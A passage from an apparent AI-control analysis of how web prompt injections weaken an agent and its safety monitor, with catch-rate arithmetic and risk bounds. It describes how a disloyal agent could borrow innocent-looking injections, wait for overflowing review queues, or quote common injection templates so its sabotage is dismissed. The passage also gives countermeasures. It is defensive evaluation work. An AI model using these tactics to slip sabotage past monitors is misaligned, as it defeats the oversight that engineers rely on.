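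A disloyal agent can write injections itself, so a stranger's text is useful to it only if that text works better or is less incriminating. Being less incriminating can matter even when the text works no better. In the earlier example, failed injections drew attention, so an agent with a q of 5% did better by not injecting, even though it then had a 90% chance of being caught.

If a failed injection looks like an innocent quotation, it may draw no extra attention. In that case, the company catches the agent 85.6% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02), so borrowing an injection now helps the agent, even though the monitor and q are the same. Evaluators should therefore let the red team quote any public text the agent could reach, and separately measure how often the company catches sabotage after a borrowed injection fails.

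A company can make outside injections closer to a matter of chance by not letting the agent choose which pages to read. For example, ordinary software could fetch documentation from a fixed list of sites and attach it to the task before the agent starts. The agent could still choose which passages to quote, so the list would have to exclude pages that strangers can edit.

The company can also check whether its agent encounters injections more often than chance would predict. At the average rate, the smaller company's agent would read 0.24 affected pages a month, and it would read three or more by chance in only about 0.2% of months. Such a month could mean that an outsider is targeting the company or that the agent is seeking out injections. There could also be an innocent explanation, because the affected hosts had an average of 34 such pages each, and an agent that visits one host may read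 several of its pages. Three pages on three unrelated sites would be more suspicious. An agent that needs only one injection would easily pass this check.

### False alarms and the engineers' time

Outside text can also weaken the safeguards by raising the monitor's scores. A monitor may notice an injection in a quoted page and reasonably flag the action, but the flag still takes up an engineer's time. In the summarising test, the commercial models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. A small monitor may therefore raise fewer of these alarms, but only because it misses more injections.

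More than half of the 15,387 web injections (8,469) try to make the model produce junk. A monitor that follows one may return no usable score, so the company has to decide in advance what happens to unscored actions. If they go through, a disloyal agent can avoid review by causing the same failure, but sending them to an engineer takes up review time.

Suppose a larger company's monitor flags 200 actions a day and its engineers have time to check 200. Injections from outside attackers then raise the number of flags to 800 a day. If the engineers pick at random, each flagged action has a 25% chance of review. Sabotage that the monitor flags 90% of the time now reaches a human only 22.5% of the time, even though the monitor recognises it as well as before.

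Ordinary browsing is unlikely to cause 600 extra flags a day. At the average rate for the web, even a company that reads 10 million pages a month would encounter fewer than three affected pages a day. But an attacker could flood the company with bug reports, or hundreds of agents could quote the same affected page.

Because the texts repeat, software could group the flags that share a template. If the 600 extra flags came from 54 templates and an engineer checked one example of each, 146 reviews would remain for the other 200 flags, and their chance of review would rise from 25% to 73%. But a disloyal agent could quote a common template beside its sabotage and have the whole edit dismissed with its group. To prevent this, the company could remove the recognised text and have the monitor score the rest of the action again before anyone dismisses it.

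An agent that notices the backlog can also wait for a busy day, so its relevant chance of being caught is 22.5%, whatever the monthly average. The company could pause its agents when the queue overflows, which protects the safety estimate but lets outsiders stop the company's work by flooding the queue. It could instead pause only the actions that could do serious harm and let the rest continue.

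### Combining the risks

One page may hijack both the agent and the monitor. If each is hijacked on 1% of affected pages, the share that hijacks both could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, reaching 1% if every page that hijacks the agent also hijacks the monitor. For the company that reads 81 affected pages a month, the expected number of these double failures is therefore between 0 and 0.81 a month. Multiplying the two rates would give 0.008, but that assumes independence, and the same text may work on both models. The company can narrow the range by running the agent and the monitor together on the same pages.

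It also needs the chance that harm gets through either because of an outsider or because of a disloyal agent. Let A be the event that an outside injection lets something harmful through this month, and B the event that the agent's own sabotage gets through. Whatever the connection between them:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Suppose the company keeps P(A) to 1% and its safety estimate is 0.90, so that P(B) is 10% for a single attempt. The combined risk is then between 10%, the larger of the two, and 11%, their sum. Assuming independence would give 10.9%, so the company gains almost nothing from an assumption it can't defend. There is good reason to doubt independence here, because a newly published text that beats the monitor would help outsiders and the agent at the same time.

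Both inputs have to cover the same month. If the agent might make five attempts, P(B) must be the chance that at least one gets through. If the agent can wait for a busy day, the company has to calculate P(B) for that day. The 10% also assumes that the agent is disloyal and attempts sabotage, so the 11% is an upper limit under that assumption, not a forecast of how often harm will occur. The company should therefore also report the outside rate and the safety estimate separately.

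The sum becomes useless when the risks are large. If P(A) were 55% and P(B) 51.5%, the sum would exceed 100%, and the company would know only that the combined risk is between 55% and 100%. The company would have to reduce both risks before the sum could support a decision to deploy the agent.
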